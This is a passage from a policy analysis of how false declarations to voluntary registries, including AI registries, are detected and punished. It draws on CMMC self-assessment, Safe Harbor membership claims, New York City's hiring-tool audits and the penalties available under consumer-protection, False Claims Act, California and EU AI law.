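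The argument about cost is weaker. Troutman (2026) reports a Small Business Administration estimate that compliance can cost a small firm about $593,800 with an outside assessment and $388,600 with a self-assessment. The firms in the two groups may differ, but by these figures about two-thirds of the cost would remain without an outside assessor, because most of the money goes toward meeting the security requirements, which the suspension left in force.

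In its reply to the department, the Cyber AB called self-assessment "a failed methodology" even with the threat of the False Claims Act behind it. It added that about 2,000 contractors had already obtained certificates, and that most of the assessment firms are small businesses that have met the same requirements. The Cyber AB has an interest in this view because its own position depends on outside assessment. Its most persuasive evidence is its admission that its own self-assessments had lacked rigour. It explained that security staff who report a gap to their managers may seem to be reporting their own failure.

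The department could combine self-assessment, government inspection and third-party certification, which the Cyber AB argued were its only three options. If the figures in Tarn's example applied to contractors, the department would need to send assessors to one company in eight, chosen at random, and impose a large penalty for a false score. Each of the 370 teams would then do about 11 assessments a year. The real gain and penalty will vary from company to company, but assessing a random eighth would cost far less than assessing every company and would cover many times more companies than the government checks now.

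For now, the department relies on self-assessments and selected government assessments. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the department had received more than 1,100 responses to its review by September, and that over half of the respondents supported the pause. Many of them would have had to pay for the assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in late October the department's task force set out short- and medium-term steps for fixing the programme.

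### Claiming to be on a list

Some false declarations are much easier to catch. Since 2000, American companies have been able to join voluntary frameworks for receiving personal data from Europe, first Safe Harbor, then Privacy Shield, and since 2023 the Data Privacy Framework. A company certifies to the US Commerce Department each year that it follows the framework's privacy principles, and its name goes on a public list. Anyone can compare the list with what a company claims on its website.

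Galexia, an Australian consultancy, checked claims of Safe Harbor membership and found 206 false ones in 2008 and 427 in 2013. Current membership rose from 1,109 to 3,246 over the same period, so there were fewer false claims per member. Many of the companies making false claims had once been members and had let their certification lapse, much as Tarn forgot its registry entry.

The Federal Trade Commission treats a false claim of membership as a deceptive business practice. In January 2014 it settled with 12 companies that still claimed to be certified after their certifications had lapsed, including the file-sharing company BitTorrent and three American football teams. None paid a fine, but they agreed not to misrepresent their participation again, and the commission could seek civil penalties if they did. For a first offence, L was therefore legal costs and some embarrassment.

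Nearly all of the 39 cases the commission brought under Safe Harbor concerned false claims of membership. Very few tested whether a genuine member handled data as it had promised, which is harder to investigate and matters more to the people whose data is involved.

Under Privacy Shield, the Commerce Department began checking 30 companies a month, or about 7 per cent of the roughly 5,000 members each year. In its 2019 review, the European Commission welcomed the checks but noted that they mostly covered formal matters, such as whether a privacy policy was online. It also complained that the department searched for false claims mainly among companies that had applied or had once been members. Companies that falsely claimed membership without ever contacting the department were therefore the least likely to be caught.

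### The same employers, checked twice

New York City's law on automated hiring tools provides a rare measure of q, the chance that a check finds a problem. Since July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool to screen candidates must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. It must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The law is compulsory, but it covers only tools that largely replace or strongly influence a human decision, and employers judge for themselves whether their tools do.

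The city's consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. Auditors from the state comptroller's office reviewed the same companies and reported at least 17 potential cases in December 2025. If all 17 were violations and included the one the department found, the department detected about 6 per cent of them. The department's share may be higher, because the auditors did not prove that every case was a violation.

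With q at 0.06, Tarn would profit from a false answer even if the registry checked every entry, because its expected loss would be only $120,000. Better-trained reviewers would therefore help more than additional reviews.

The city also relied heavily on complaints, but it received only two in the law's first two years. The comptroller's auditors tested the city's helpline with calls about hiring tools, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the right department. Most candidates wouldn't know they had reason to complain, because an employer that breaks the law may not tell them it uses a tool. Fines start at up to $500 and rise to $1,500 for later violations, but each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation.

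Researchers who searched the websites of 391 employers for a study published in 2024 found 18 bias audits. Outsiders could not tell from the websites whether any of the other 373 employers had broken the law, since some used no such tool and others may have decided that the law did not cover theirs.

### Which penalties reach a voluntary AI registry

A false entry on a voluntary registry can have legal consequences even if the registry has no legal powers of its own. The table lists the main ones for American and European developers.

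| Penalty | Who can use it | What it covers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delisting | The registry | Any entry that breaks its rules | Costs no more than the listing is worth |
| Damages or termination | The buyer | Promises written into the contract | The buyer has to discover and prove the breach |
| Consumer-protection law | Regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission | Misleading claims to customers | Often no fine for a first offence |
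| False Claims Act | The US government or a whistleblower | Knowingly false claims for federal money | Does not cover purely private sales |
| California's frontier AI law | The state's attorney general | False or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Does not cover most developers |
| EU AI Act | National authorities | Misleading answers to authorities and certifiers | Does not cover an entry on a private registry |

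Delisting is the only penalty a registry can impose by itself, and it is usually too small. If Tarn's listing brings in $50,000 of profit a year, a one-year removal does little to deter a false declaration that saves $200,000. Delisting becomes more serious if buyers refuse to deal with unlisted companies, or if the registry publishes the reason. Without a published reason, buyers can't tell whether the registry removed an entry or the company withdrew it.

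The insurer that buys Tarn's chatbot could use its contract to get more protection. The contract could repeat the registry's statement about customer data as a warranty, let the insurer inspect training logs, and require a refund if the statement turns out to be false. It could also fix in advance a sum that Tarn must pay for a false statement, although courts in some countries refuse to enforce a sum that is out of all proportion to the buyer's interest. A small customer that accepts Tarn's standard terms will probably get none of these protections.

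Consumer-protection law is the most useful public remedy because it covers voluntary statements and, in the United States, the regulator doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. The Federal Trade Commission has used it against the kinds of claims that appear in AI registries. In December 2024 it alleged that IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, had claimed to train on millions of faces when it had used images of about 100,000 people. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate, when independent testing found it was 53 per cent accurate on general text. Both companies accepted orders about their future claims and neither paid a fine, so the main deterrent, as with the privacy frameworks, is the penalty for a second offence.

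The False Claims Act has much larger penalties and rewards the insiders who are most likely to know the truth. It would apply if Tarn sold its chatbot to a federal agency and knowingly made a false statement that mattered to the agency's decision to pay. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a manager could not escape liability by deliberately not asking. It does not include honest mistakes. If Tarn sells only to private insurers, its head of security could not bring a claim under the Act. False statements on the government's software attestation form, since withdrawn, also risked liability under the Act.

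New laws on advanced AI punish some false statements directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models and how they manage it. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are exempt. A similar New York law, due to take effect in January 2027, sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

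California's ban is not limited to documents that the law requires, so it should also cover what a frontier developer writes in a voluntary report, such as one filed under the Hiroshima process. But a $1 million fine is small for a company with revenue in the billions. If a false statement were worth $10 million to such a company, the fine alone would not deter it even if the state caught every case. The law protects certain employees who report serious risks, but unlike the False Claims Act, it doesn't offer them a share of the penalty.

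The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher, for giving incorrect or misleading information in response to a request from authorities or official certifiers. This would not cover Tarn's answers to a private registry. But if a regulator later asked Tarn the same question, repeating the false answer could expose the company to such a fine.

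All these remedies depend on proving what Tarn declared, when it declared it and what it knew. A registry can help by keeping every old version of an entry and requiring a named executive to sign each one. It can also list only companies that agree to random checks and to publication of the results. Tarn could still refuse to hand over its training logs, so the rules should treat a refusal as a failed check.
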